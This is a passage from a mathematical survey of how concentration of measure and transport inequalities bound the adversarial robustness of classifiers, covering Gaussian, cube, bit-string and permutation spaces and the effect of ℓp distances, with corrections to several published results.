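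When only the average displacement is limited, the worst shift moves the inputs nearest to the error region into it, up to the threshold distance at which the average reaches its limit. This takes a much smaller average displacement than the limit needed when every input has the same one. For the standard Gaussian again, with errors in a half-space of probability 1%, a limit on each input's displacement has to be 2.33 before half the inputs become errors, whereas an average displacement of 0.77 is enough. An average of 2.33 turns every input into an error, which no finite limit per input can do.

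The transport inequality gives the extreme case of such a shift with no need to calculate thresholds. Restricting a class's distribution to the points the classifier gets wrong produces a distribution within Wasserstein-1 distance b_k of the original, on which the classifier is always wrong.

### Independent coordinates

Transport inequalities extend from single coordinates to whole inputs when the coordinates are independent. Suppose an input has two independent parts, each with a distribution satisfying T2(c), and let ν be any distribution over pairs. We can move ν onto the product distribution by moving the first part and then, for each value of that part, moving the conditional distribution of the second. Squared Euclidean distances add across the parts, and relative entropy is the sum of a term for the first part and a term for the second given the first. Adding the two inequalities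 therefore gives T2(c) for the pair, with the same c, and repeating the step gives it for any number of parts. Talagrand's one-dimensional proof thus extends to the standard Gaussian in n dimensions, where c stays at 1 while typical distances grow like √n.

T1 instead extends to a distance that adds up the unsquared distances in each coordinate, and the constant grows from c to nc. This is still useful for Hamming distance. By Pinsker's inequality, strings of n independent symbols satisfy T1(n/4) for any alphabet, even if the distribution varies by position. With 1% error, half of all strings are then within about 2.11√n changes of an error. For uniformly random bits, the sharper bound is 1.17√n, which for 1,000 bits means 37 flips instead of 67, but its proof depends on the shape of the slowest-growing sets.

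Those sets are not fully known for the unit cube with uniform inputs and Euclidean distance. *Large Deviations Principle for Isoperimetry and Its Equivalence to Nonlinear Log-Sobolev Inequalities* (Yu, 2025) gives 1/π² as the best T2 constant for one coordinate, and so for the cube in every dimension. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, then 99% of inputs are within 6.07/π = 1.93 of an error, while two random points of the cube in 3,072 dimensions are typically about 22.6 apart.

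Isoperimetry also gives a bound for the cube, by comparison with the Gaussian. At this error rate, the best simple comparison gives 1.86, slightly better than the 1.93 from transport. When the error rate is one in a million and the bound has to cover all but a millionth of the inputs, transport is better, at 3.35 against 3.79.

### Equivalence with concentration

Marton's argument derives concentration from transport, and there are theorems in the opposite direction too. Sergey Bobkov and Friedrich Götze characterised T1 through functions f that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that moving an input by some distance changes f by at most that distance. In the form that Gozlan and Léonard give, T1(c) holds if and only if every such function satisfies

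E[exp(s·(f − E[f]))] ≤ exp(c·s²/2) for all s ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is the exact value for a normal variable with variance c, so the condition means that no 1-Lipschitz function has heavier tails than that variable. The distance from an input to the nearest error is 1-Lipschitz and equals zero on the whole error region. If its mean is m, the tail bound implies that the standard risk is at most exp(−m²/(2c)).

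For T2 the equivalence involves all dimensions at once. Gozlan (2008), in *A characterization of dimension free concentration in terms of transportation inequalities*, considers n independent draws from μ as a single input, with Euclidean distance between such inputs. He proves that μ satisfies T2(c) if and only if there are constants r₀ and k, the same for every n, such that the expansion by r of any set with at least half the probability leaves out at most

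k·exp(−(r − r₀)²/(2c)) for all r ≥ r₀.

One direction follows from Marton's argument combined with the extension to products. For the converse, Gozlan treats the n draws as a sample and measures the distance W₂ between the sample's own distribution and μ. Changing the sample by a Euclidean distance r changes this W₂ distance by at most r/√n, and its median tends to zero as n grows. By concentration, the probability that it exceeds u is then at most about exp(−nu²/(2c)). By Sanov's theorem, a standard result on large samples, the probability that the sample resembles a given distribution ν is about exp(−n·KL(ν‖μ)). If some ν lay at distance u from μ with a relative entropy below u²/(2c), samples would resemble it more often than the concentration bound allows. So no such ν exists, which is the inequality T2(c).

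A single fair random bit satisfies T1(1/4), but it doesn't satisfy T2 for any c. Changing the probability of a 1 from 0.5 to 0.5 + δ has a squared transport cost of δ and a relative entropy of only about 2δ², so the required constant is about 1/(4δ), which grows without limit as δ shrinks. By Gozlan's theorem, the concentration of bit strings in Euclidean distance must therefore get worse with dimension. For example, half of all 100-bit strings have at most 50 ones. About 2% have more than 60 ones, which puts them over 10 flips from that half, or a Euclidean distance of more than 3.2. With 10,000 bits, the top 2% are over 100 flips away, a distance of more than 10. This distance grows like the fourth root of the number of bits, n, but it still shrinks relative to typical distances, which grow like the square root of n.

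For data with independent, identically distributed coordinates, T2 is necessary and sufficient for Gaussian robustness limits that do not weaken as the dimension grows. For one fixed distribution, T2 is stronger than Marton's argument requires, since T1 with a small constant is enough. Gozlan, Roberto and Samson (2010) later gave another proof of the equivalence for T2.

### Exponentially small error regions

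The transport inequality T2 also follows from a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which bounds relative entropy by Fisher information. Fisher information measures how sharply the ratio of two densities varies from point to point. Felix Otto and Cédric Villani proved this implication in 2000, and *Hypercontractivity of Hamilton–Jacobi Equations* (Bobkov, Gentil and Ledoux, 2001) proved it another way, using a family of differential equations. T2 does not in general imply a logarithmic Sobolev inequality.

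Yu connects logarithmic Sobolev inequalities to isoperimetry itself, for sets of probability e^(−αn) in a product of n copies of a space. A set's relative growth rate is the rate at which its probability starts to increase when we expand it, divided by its probability. Under conditions on curvature and tails, Yu proves that the lowest relative growth rate among these sets, divided by √n, tends to √Θ(α) as n grows. Here Θ(α) is the largest convex function of α that never exceeds the lowest Fisher information a distribution on a single copy can have when its relative entropy is at least α. This reduces a geometric problem on the whole product to one about distributions on a single copy.

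For the Gaussian this limit is √(2α), which agrees with the exact inequality. For the cube it grows much faster, roughly like 2e^α for large α. Very small sets therefore expand far more quickly in the cube than under the Gaussian, and balls around the cube's corners are nearly the slowest to expand. In general, the sets that attain the limit consist of the points where a sum of functions, one for each coordinate, exceeds a threshold. Half-spaces have this form, with each function proportional to its coordinate.

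Such sets are smaller than the error regions of practical classifiers. With 3,072 coordinates, α = 0.01 corresponds to an error rate of about 5 in 10¹⁴, and an error rate of 1% corresponds to α = 0.0015. For a fixed error rate as the dimension grows, Yu proves only upper and lower bounds and lists the exact answer as an open problem. On the cube, the slowest growth is between 2.51 and 3.14 times the Gaussian value, so an exact solution could shorten the cube's isoperimetric distances by at most about a fifth.

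## Which metric spaces guarantee sublinear perturbations?

On the unit sphere in n dimensions, the concentration function α(b) is at most ½·exp(−nb²/2). Bounds of the same form, with different constants, hold for cubes, bit strings, permutations and rotations. The two-step theorem turns each bound into a limit on robustness.

### Normal Lévy families

A Lévy family is a sequence of metric probability spaces, usually one for each dimension n, whose concentration function at every fixed distance b > 0 tends to zero as n grows. In a normal Lévy family it does so at a Gaussian rate. There are constants k1 and k2, the same for every n, such that

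α(b) ≤ k1·exp(−k2·b²·n).

Suppose a classifier has error rate ε, and we want the adversarial risk to reach 1 − γ. The two-step theorem needs a budget b₁ with α(b₁) < ε to reach half the inputs, and a further b₂ with α(b₂) ≤ γ to reach the rest. Solving for each distance gives a total budget of

b = √(ln(k1/ε)/(k2·n)) + √(ln(k1/γ)/(k2·n)),

or anything slightly larger. Mahloujifar and colleagues print this theorem with both logarithms under a single root, although their proof adds the two budgets as above. The printed version is too small. Take a Gaussian whose coordinates have standard deviation 1/√n, so that k1 = k2 = ½, and let the errors fill a half-space of probability 1%. Reaching 99% of inputs takes 4.65/√n. The sum gives 5.59/√n, which is enough, but the single root gives 3.96/√n.

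The error rate may fall as n grows. If it falls like exp(−√n), b₁ is about n^(−1/4)/√k2, which still tends to zero. Only an error rate that falls exponentially in n keeps b₁ from tending to zero.

The definition of a normal Lévy family places no condition on the typical distance between inputs. Intervals of length 1/√n with the uniform distribution form such a family, but only because the whole space shrinks as fast as the perturbation budget. Perturbations are sublinear only if the typical distance shrinks more slowly than 1/√n or does not shrink at all.

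### The standard examples

Mahloujifar and colleagues list the best-known families of such spaces. For inputs with independent coordinates, they use a bound from Talagrand's *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces* (1994). *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs* (Chatterjee, 2005) reviews Maurey's theorem on permutations and Gromov and Milman's on rotations. The table gives perturbation budgets that suffice when the classifier has 1% error and n is large. Inputs are uniformly distributed unless the first column lists another distribution.

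| Inputs | Distance | Typical distance | Budget to reach half | Budget to reach 99% | Source inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere | Euclidean | 1.41 | 2.33/√n | 4.65/√n | Lévy's isoperimetric inequality |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1/√n per coordinate | Euclidean | 1.41 | 2.33/√n | 4.65/√n | Gaussian isoperimetric inequality |
| Unit ball | Euclidean | 1.41 | 2.33/√n | 4.65/√n | Lévy's, by projection |
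| Unit cube | Euclidean | 0.41√n | 0.93 | 1.86 | Gaussian, by a Lipschitz map |
| n random bits | Hamming | 0.5n | 1.16√n | 2.33√n | Harper's inequality |
| n independent symbols, any distribution | Hamming | depends on the symbols | 2.30√n | 3.03√n | Talagrand's product bound |
| Permutations of n items | Hamming | n − 1 | 18.4√n | 36.8√n | Maurey's theorem |
| Rotations of n-dimensional space | Euclidean, between matrices | 1.41√n | 5.75/√n | 11.5/√n | Gromov and Milman's theorem |

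Because of the constants, the permutation budget for 99% of inputs exceeds n until n passes about 1,360, so the bound gives no information about shorter permutations.

For rotations, the budget is a share of order 1/n of the typical distance, rather than 1/√n, because an n-by-n rotation matrix has about n²/2 free parameters and the share is still of order one over the square root of the number of parameters. The share also depends on which distance is used. *Topological groups* lists the same family under the operator distance, which is the furthest apart that two rotations can send the same unit vector. This distance never exceeds the one in the table, so the same budgets suffice, but two random rotations are only about 2 apart under it, which makes the share 1/√n.

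Other distances used for images and vectors, such as the largest change to any coordinate, give different perturbation budgets, and the budget for the cube depends heavily on which distance is used.

### 10,000 random bits

Harper proved in 1966 that, for uniformly random bits, the slowest-growing sets are Hamming balls, such as the set of all strings with at most k ones. Flipping up to r bits expands this ball to the strings with at most k + r ones, so the problem reduces to counting strings by their number of ones. Diochnos and colleagues use Nigmatullin's version of the theorem, which also covers sets whose size falls between those of two balls.

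In a random string of 10,000 bits, the number of ones has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50. A ball around the all-zeros string that contains 1% of the probability extends to about 4,884 ones, 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Expanding it to cover half the strings takes about 116 flips, and expanding it to cover 99% takes about 233, which extends it to about 5,116 ones. Two random strings differ in about 5,000 positions, so these distances are 2.3% and 4.7% of the typical distance between strings.

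The large-n formula from Diochnos and colleagues agrees. It gives a budget of (√n/2)·(Φ⁻¹(target risk) − Φ⁻¹(error rate)), which here is 116.3 flips for a target risk of 50% and 232.6 for 99%. They round the coefficients up to 1.17√n and 2.34√n, or 117 and 234 flips. In the worst case, 116 flips cover 49.7% of strings, 117 cover more than half, and 233 are just enough to cover 99%. Diochnos and colleagues also give simpler bounds, valid for every n, of 1.52√n and 3.04√n, or about 152 and 304 flips.

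### Any independent coordinates

Talagrand's product bound does not require bits. The coordinates can be letters, colours or whole patches of an image, with any distribution, as long as they are independent. Let D be the number of coordinates we must change to turn an input into an error. Then

Pr[D ≥ k] ≤ exp(−k²/n)/μ(E).

For 10,000 coordinates and a 1% error rate, this guarantees that half of all inputs are within 230 coordinate changes of an error and 99% are within 303. For random bits, these bounds are 2.0 and 1.3 times those from Harper's inequality.

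The proof adds one coordinate at a time and bounds the average of exp(tD) for a number t > 0. Suppose the bound holds for n coordinates, and consider an input whose extra coordinate has the value ω. We can keep ω and move to an error that also ends in ω, or we can use one change on the last coordinate and move to an error with any last value. We apply the bound for n coordinates to both options and take the smaller bound. We then need an inequality about only one function of ω, the ratio between the probabilities of the two target sets. In the worst case this ratio takes two values equally often, and the new coordinate multiplies the average by at most exp(t²/4). After n coordinates the average is at most exp(t²n/4)/μ(E). Since exp(tD) is at least exp(tk) whenever D ≥ k, choosing t = 2k/n gives the result.

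Martingales give a slightly better bound. A martingale is a sequence of random values in which the expected next value always equals the current one. If we reveal an input one coordinate at a time, the successive expected values of D form a martingale, and each coordinate can change D by at most 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, D is b or more below its mean with probability at most exp(−2b²/n), and the same holds above the mean. Since D is zero on the error region, its mean is at most √(n·ln(1/μ(E))/2), which is 152 in the example. For all but at most a fraction γ of inputs, D exceeds its mean by no more than √(n·ln(1/γ)/2). At least half the inputs are therefore within 211 changes of the error region, and at least 99% are within 303.

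Marton's transport argument gives the same formula, and so does a refinement of the induction. Talagrand suggests, without proof, that fair bits are the least concentrated case. If so, most of the gap between 116 and 211 comes from the proof methods rather than from some product spaces being less vulnerable than random strings.

Independence alone does not guarantee small perturbations. If 10,000 independent bits each equal 1 with probability 0.01, two such strings typically differ in only 198 positions, so a budget of 230 is uninformative. A sharper bound for biased bits replaces the factor n/4 in the exponent's denominator with p(1 − p)n, where p is the probability of a 1, plus a correction that vanishes as n grows. For p = 0.01 and very large n, the budget needed to reach half the inputs is then about 0.42√n, while the typical distance is 0.0198n.

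The martingale method also works for permutations, even though their positions are not independent. We reveal where each item goes, one at a time. If two permutations agree so far but differ in the next item, a swap that changes two positions makes them agree on it. Chatterjee describes a general theorem of Milman and Schechtman that uses such steps in any group with a suitable chain of subgroups. With n steps of normalised length 2/n, the theorem gives Maurey's bound α(b) ≤ 2·exp(−nb²/64).

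### Curvature and log-concave densities

On a curved space such as a sphere, shortest paths that start out parallel draw together. Ricci curvature measures this effect, averaged over directions, and is positive when the paths converge. If the Ricci curvature is at least K > 0 everywhere, the uniform distribution on the space satisfies the transport inequality T2(1/K). By Marton's argument, a classifier with 1% error on uniform inputs then has an error within 6.07/√K of 99% of inputs. The unit sphere in n dimensions has K = n − 2. The curvature of the rotation groups also grows in proportion to n, which implies Gromov and Milman's theorem.

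In flat space, the shape of the density can play the same role. For a density exp(−U(x)), the Bakry–Émery condition requires the second derivative of U along any straight line to be at least K. Chatterjee states that this implies a logarithmic Sobolev inequality with constant 1/K, which in turn implies T2(1/K). The standard Gaussian has U = |x|²/2 plus a constant, so K = 1. Adding any convex function to U preserves the condition, so we can reshape the Gaussian in many ways, even making its coordinates strongly dependent, and keep the same robustness limit. On a curved space, the condition applies to the sum of the Ricci curvature and the second derivative of U.

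A density is log-concave if U is convex, which allows K = 0. Log-concavity alone does not guarantee T2, although Dohmatob lists log-concave densities among those that satisfy it. The exponential density exp(−x) on the positive numbers is log-concave, but its tail is too heavy for it to satisfy T2 with any constant.

Positive curvature is not necessary either. The unit cube is flat with a constant density, so K = 0, but it satisfies T2(1/π²). For spaces where the combined curvature is never negative, Yu orders the best constants, defined so that a larger constant means stronger concentration. The curvature constant is at most the logarithmic Sobolev constant, which is at most the transport constant, which equals the constant for dimension-free concentration. The logarithmic Sobolev constant is also at least a quarter of the concentration constant, so strong concentration on these spaces always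 comes with a logarithmic Sobolev inequality almost as strong, even where the curvature is zero.

### Spectral gaps and the 2026 proof of the KLS conjecture

The Poincaré inequality asks for less. It states that every smooth function f satisfies

variance of f ≤ C·(average of |∇f|²).

The number 1/C is called the spectral gap. The distance from an input to the nearest error has slope at most 1, so its variance is at most C. This distance is zero with probability ε, so Cantelli's inequality gives ε ≤ C/(C + m²), where m is the mean distance, and hence m ≤ √(C·(1/ε − 1)). With 1% error, the mean distance is at most 9.95√C. The median differs from the mean by at most one standard deviation, so half of all inputs lie within 10.95√C of an error. This bound is crude, since for the standard Gaussian C = 1 and the true figure is 2.33, but it doesn't depend on the dimension.

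More careful arguments from the spectral gap replace 1/√ε by ln(1/ε), which is the best possible in general. For example, suppose the coordinates are independent with density exp(−x), and the classifier errs when the first one exceeds 4.61, which has probability 1%. Half the inputs are then within 3.91 of an error. At an error rate of one in a million, that distance is 13.1, compared with 4.75 for a Gaussian of the same variance. Perturbations at a fixed error rate are still sublinear, but if we divide all distances by √n, these spaces form a Lévy family that is not normal, because α(b) is at least ½·exp(−b√n).

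The same is true of every log-concave distribution with equal variance in all directions. Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured in 1995 that for log-concave distributions, half-spaces are the slowest-growing sets up to a universal constant factor. An equivalent statement is that C is at most a universal constant times the largest variance in any direction. *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, 2026) proves the conjecture. A paper by Zhang, cited in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures* (2026), also gives a bound that does not grow with n.

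If the variance is 1 in every direction, two inputs are typically √(2n) apart, while the theorem shows that half of all inputs lie within a distance of an error, where that distance depends only on the error rate. At the end of 2025, the best bound, according to *The Localization Method for High-Dimensional Inequalities* (2025), allowed C to grow like log n, and a 2026 paper by Letwin lowered this to √(log n). Even the 2025 bound was enough for sublinear perturbations, because the distance to an error grows only like √C. The new result removes this growth and doesn't require independent coordinates or strict curvature.

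### Products, Lipschitz images and changes of density

We can often show that a distribution is concentrated by building it from simpler ones. If independent parts satisfy T2 or a logarithmic Sobolev inequality with different constants, their product satisfies the same inequality with the worst of those constants. One badly scaled coordinate can therefore ruin the bound. For example, an input might have 3,072 independent normal coordinates, one with standard deviation 100 and the rest with standard deviation 1. At 1% error, the bound guarantees that half the inputs lie within 233 of an error, but two inputs are typically only about 162 apart. The bound is tight because the errors may lie at one end of the high-variance coordinate.

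Lipschitz maps also preserve concentration. Suppose we draw z from a concentrated space and output T(z), where T never stretches a distance by more than a factor L. The points that T sends to errors have the same total probability as the errors. If z is within b of such a point, then T(z) is within L·b of an error. So multiplying any perturbation budget for z by L gives a budget for the outputs.

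This argument gives the table's results for the ball and the cube. Dropping two coordinates from a uniformly random point on the unit sphere in n + 2 dimensions gives a uniformly random point in the unit ball in n dimensions. Dropping coordinates never increases a distance, so the sphere's budgets also hold for the ball. For the cube, we apply the function Φ to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1. The steepest slope of Φ is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, which reduces the Gaussian budgets of 2.33 and 4.65 to 0.93 and 1.86. The typical distance shrinks a little more, to 0.29 of its Gaussian value, so the budgets are larger relative to it. Fawzi and colleagues use the same principle for images that a smooth function generates from Gaussian noise. Their limit is weak if the function stretches some directions far more than it spreads typical images apart.

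Changing the density is riskier in high dimensions. A result of Holley and Stroock covers densities multiplied by exp(V(x)) and rescaled, where V lies between −v and v. In Chatterjee's version, the logarithmic Sobolev constant grows by a factor of at most exp(4v). If we alter each of 3,072 independent coordinates with v = 0.01, the changes add up to v = 30.72, and the bound allows a factor of about 10⁵³. Applying the result to each coordinate separately and then taking the product gives a factor of only 1.04, but requires the coordinates to stay independent.

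A more direct argument for robustness applies when the new density is nowhere more than V times the old one. A set of errors with probability ε under the new distribution then has probability at least ε/V under the old. To leave at most a fraction γ of inputs out of the adversary's reach under the new distribution, it is enough to leave at most γ/V out of reach under the old. We can therefore use the old bound with both probabilities divided by V. For the standard Gaussian with V = 1,000, the perturbation budget that takes 1% error to 99% adversarial risk rises from 4.65 to 8.53. In 3,072 dimensions, that is only 11% of the typical distance between two Gaussian samples. But if V grows exponentially with the dimension n, like exp(vn), the budget grows like 2√(2vn). This is a fixed share of the typical distance, 2√v, so the bound no longer guarantees sublinear perturbations.

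## How does the choice of distance change the bound?

An attacker who adds 0.01 to one coordinate of an image makes a change of size 0.01 in every ℓp distance. Adding 0.01 to all 3,072 coordinates makes a change of size 30.7 in ℓ1 and 0.55 in ℓ2, but only 0.01 in ℓ∞. The ℓp size of a change v is (|v₁|^p + … + |vₙ|^p)^(1/p), and for p = ∞ it is the largest |vᵢ|. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that neither ℓ2 nor ℓ∞ perfectly models human perception. The choice between them matters a great deal for the theorems, because a budget that is tiny in one distance can be large in another.

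### The cube theorem

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in the unit cube. Shafahi and colleagues prove a limit for the cube under the original-label definition, so it also covers classifiers that make no errors. The theorem has two conditions. The density of a class must nowhere exceed U times the uniform density, and the classifier must give that class's label to a share f of the cube that is at most one half. At most one class can violate the second condition. For p ≤ 2, the probability that a random member of the class is correctly labelled and safe at budget b is then at most

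U·[1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − f) + √(2π)·b·n^(1/2 − 1/p))].

For p > 2 the bound is the same as for p = 2.

The proof follows the one for the sphere and gets the ℓ2 expansion from the map from a standard Gaussian onto the cube. A change with ℓ2 norm r has ℓp norm at most r·n^(1/p − 1/2) when p ≤ 2, which gives the power of n in the formula. When p > 2, its ℓp norm is at most r, so no power of n appears.

In 3,072 dimensions, the cube's ℓ2 diameter is 55. With b = 1 in ℓ2, U = 1 and f = ½, the bound shows that at least 99.4% of the class is misclassified or within the attacker's reach. U = 1 is artificial, though, because such a class fills the whole cube evenly, so a classifier that gives it half the cube already misclassifies half its members. With two classes that each fill their own half evenly, U is 2 and the bound is 98.8%. With ten classes that each fill a tenth evenly, U is 10 but f is only 0.1,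 and the bound rises to 99.9%.

Shafahi and colleagues also give a simpler formula for f ≤ ½, in which the safe share is at most U·exp(−πb²)/(2π). The denominator should be 2πb, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) restates it. Without the b, the formula fails for small budgets. At b = 0.1 and U = 1, it would leave at most 15% of the cube safe, but expanding the half where x₁ ≤ ½ by 0.1 leaves 40% safe. An appendix has 2π instead of π in the exponent, which would change 99.4% to 99.97%.

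Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues express the budget as a mean squared change per pixel value, b²/n. For b = 1 and n = 3,072, the root-mean-square change is 0.018, or 4.6 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it is 0.7 steps. The comparison assumes that U stays moderate as the resolution grows, but they find that real image classes are too localised for this assumption to hold.

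We get a stronger statement if we only require some member of the class to be vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues show that such a member exists in ℓ2 whenever f < ½ and the class's possible inputs fill at least ½·exp(−πb²) of the cube. For b = 10, the budget in their examples of attacked photographs, that fraction is about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁷. This is less extreme than it looks, because in 3,072 dimensions a cube with sides of 0.90 has about the same volume.

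### Changing only a few coordinates

Some attacks change only a few coordinates but can set each of them to any value between 0 and 1. The cube theorem says nothing useful about these, because its bound becomes very loose as p approaches zero. Shafahi and colleagues therefore adapt Talagrand's induction over coordinates. Under the same two conditions, the share of the class that is safe from an attacker who changes at most k coordinates is at most

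2U·exp(−k²/n).

When the ceiling U is 1, changing 128 of the 3,072 coordinates is enough to reach 99.0% of the class. A sharper version of the bound, used elsewhere in the paper, lowers this number to 117. Raising U to 1,000 increases the original 128 to 194.

These changes can be large where they occur, since changing 128 coordinates by their full range moves the image a Euclidean distance of 11.3. But they can be easier to hide than the changes from an ℓ∞ attack. In one example from Shafahi and colleagues, an ℓ∞ attack makes a network label a photograph of an ox as a traffic light, but it leaves visible marks in the smooth sky. A sparse attack can put its changes in the grass, where the texture hides them.

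The table compares the distances for inputs drawn uniformly from the 3,072-dimensional cube. Each budget is enough to expand any set that fills half of the cube's volume to 99% of it.

| Distance | Sufficient budget | Typical distance between two inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed coordinates | 117 | 3,072 | 3.8% |
| ℓ1 | 51.4 | 1,024 | 5.0% |
| ℓ2 | 0.93 | 22.6 | 4.1% |
| ℓ4 | 0.93 | 3.8 | 25% |
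| ℓ∞ | 0.93 | 0.98 | 94% |

From ℓ2 upwards, the budget no longer changes with n, while the typical distance grows like n^(1/p). The perturbations are therefore still sublinear for every finite p, but the ratio of budget to typical distance falls more slowly with n when p is larger. In ℓ∞, no two points of the cube are more than 1 apart, so the ratio does not fall.

### Why the largest single change is different

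No proof can guarantee that sublinear ℓ∞ perturbations cause errors on most inputs, because some classifiers require larger ones. Suppose a classifier errs exactly when the first of 3,072 coordinates exceeds 0.99, which happens for 1% of inputs if each coordinate is uniform on [0, 1]. To cause an error, an attacker must raise that coordinate above 0.99, and changing the others doesn't help. Half of all inputs are therefore at least 0.49 away from an error, whatever the dimension. At 8/255, a common ℓ∞ budget for images, the adversarial risk is only 4.1%.

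For sets that fill half the cube, the theorem is almost exact at this budget. It guarantees that the expanded set covers at least 53.1% of the cube, and the half where x₁ ≤ ½ expands to cover 53.1%. Shafahi and colleagues likewise conclude that the weakness of their ℓ∞ bound comes from the geometry of the cube rather than from their method.

The bound is more informative when there are many classes. If 1,000 classes each fill a thousandth of the cube evenly and the classifier labels them all correctly, then f = 0.001 and U = 1,000. At least 23% of each class is then vulnerable at a budget of 8/255, and at least 58% at a budget of 0.1. These figures do not improve with dimension either.

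### A corollary that fails above ℓ2

Dohmatob states a much stronger result for ℓ∞. A corollary for flat space extends his transport theorem to every ℓp distance by multiplying the critical Euclidean budget b_k by n^(1/p − 1/2). Since b_k is proportional to the noise level σ and the factor for ℓ∞ is 1/√n, changing each coordinate by an amount of order σ/√n would defeat any imperfect classifier.

The proof uses the inequality ‖v‖₂ ≤ n^(1/2 − 1/p)·‖v‖_p, which holds for p ≥ 2 and implies that every change within an ℓp budget b has Euclidean length at most n^(1/2 − 1/p)·b. But the proof needs the converse, that every change of at most this Euclidean length stays within the ℓp budget. The converse is false in ℓ∞, because a change of Euclidean length b√n can move a single coordinate by b√n. It holds for p ≤ 2, so the corollary is correct for ℓ1 and ℓ2.

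A half-space example shows that the corollary's conclusion is wrong, as well as its proof. Suppose a class follows the standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions and the classifier errs when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, so that its error rate is 1%. The corollary gives a critical ℓ∞ budget of 0.108 and a robust accuracy of at most 1% at twice that budget, but the actual robust accuracy there is 98.3%. The median ℓ∞ distance to an error is 2.33 in every dimension.

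The correct statement comes from Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. For standard Gaussian inputs, an error region of probability a, and any p ≥ 2 including ∞,

μ(E_b) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + b).

This is the Euclidean inequality, and it still holds for p ≥ 2 because the ℓp size of a change is then at most its Euclidean length, so the ℓp expansion of a set contains its Euclidean expansion. Half-spaces with a boundary perpendicular to a coordinate axis attain equality, since the shortest way into them changes one coordinate and has the same length in every ℓp. With 5% error in 784 dimensions, the lowest possible adversarial risk at an ℓ∞ budget of 1 is therefore 26%, whereas Dohmatob's corollary gives practically 100%. By the same comparison of distances, the corollary becomes correct for p > 2 if we keep the Euclidean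 budget b_k without the extra factor.

For a Gaussian with any covariance matrix Σ, Prescott and colleagues divide b by the largest factor by which the square root of Σ can stretch a vector's ℓp norm. In ℓ∞, a direct argument gives the exact answer. If we write the input as a linear function of a standard Gaussian z, moving z by a Euclidean distance r changes each coordinate of the input by at most r times that coordinate's standard deviation. We can therefore divide b by the largest standard deviation of any coordinate, and a half-space along that coordinate attains equality. For 784 coordinates with variance 1, a correlation of ½ between every pair, and 1% error, the stretching factor gives a budget of 46 to reach half the inputs, while the direct argument gives 2.33.

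In ℓ∞, two standard Gaussian inputs are typically about 5.2 apart in 3,072 dimensions and 7.0 apart in a million dimensions, so a budget of 2.33 is 45% of the typical distance in the first case and 33% in the second. The ratio tends to zero as the dimension n grows, but only like 1/√(ln n). A change of 2.33 standard deviations is also large for a single coordinate.

Perturbation budgets are smaller on the unit sphere only because the coordinates are smaller. Shafahi and colleagues note that their sphere theorem also holds in ℓ∞, because ℓ∞ distances are never longer than Euclidean ones, so a budget of order 1/√n is enough. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n = 0.018. If the errors form a cap centered on one axis and covering 1% of the sphere's area, half of all points must change that coordinate by at least 0.042 to reach the cap, which is more than twice the coordinate's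 typical size.

### Classifiers that average many weak features

Many classifiers do become fragile at the rate in Dohmatob's corollary, for a different reason. Consider a linear classifier that errs when w·x exceeds a threshold t. Prescott and colleagues give the ℓp distance from a correctly classified input x to the error region as

(t − w·x)/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For ℓ∞ the denominator is the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose w has Euclidean length 1 and standard Gaussian inputs fall in the error region 1% of the time, so t = 2.33. If all the weight is on one coordinate, the sum is 1 and the median distance is 2.33. If the weight is spread equally over k coordinates, the sum is √k and the median distance is 2.33/√k, or 0.042 for k = 3,072. The distance shrinks because the attacker can move every coordinate slightly toward the error region, and the small effects add up.

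Dohmatob gives an example from Tsipras and colleagues in which high accuracy requires averaging many weak features. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals Y 70% of the time and −Y otherwise, and each weak feature is normal with mean ηY and variance 1. With 1,000 weak features and η = 0.1, a single weak feature predicts the label 54% of the time, but the sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η = 0.2 against the label, the weak features have the distribution of the other class, and the accuracy of this average falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays 70% accurate, because a shift of 0.2 can't change that feature's sign.

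In this task every accurate classifier is fragile. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2η is at most 7δ/3. After the attack, only the strong feature separates the classes. Any combination of features that the classifier labels correctly under attack would be an error if it came from the other class, and the strong feature makes it at most 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as likely in one class as in the other. This result does not support the general corollary, because the corollary derives fragility from the noise within one class, while the fragility here comes from a second class whose mean differs by only 0.2 in each weak feature.

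Dohmatob's experiments fit the same explanation. He ran ℓ∞ attacks on a network trained on simulated weak features and on another with 98% accuracy on MNIST. Accuracy fell slowly at first, then collapsed to chance once the attack budget passed a threshold. He reads this as support for the corollary, but the corollary is false for classifiers in general, and networks that combine many inputs would behave this way anyway.

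Training may favour such combinations even when the task does not require them. *Feature Averaging* (2024) argues that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to merge many localised features into one that separates the classes well but is easy to attack. It cites a proof that training can produce a network with perfect accuracy on unperturbed data that is still fragile to Euclidean perturbations, even when a robust network exists for the same data.

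*Robust Linear Regression* (2023) gives an ℓ∞ example in which the true model is more fragile than necessary. The task is to predict a number from d independent inputs of variance 1, where the true coefficients are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With an ℓ∞ budget of order 1/log d and vanishing noise, the true model's error under attack does not tend to zero as d grows, but the best linear predictor's does. For a million inputs and a budget of 1/ln d ≈ 0.072, which is 72 times 1/√d, an attacker can shift the true model's prediction by 1.04, since its coefficients add up to 14.4. Keeping only the first 100 coefficients reduces the shift to 0.38 but adds a typical error of 0.1 when there is no attack.

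## Which tasks escape the bounds?

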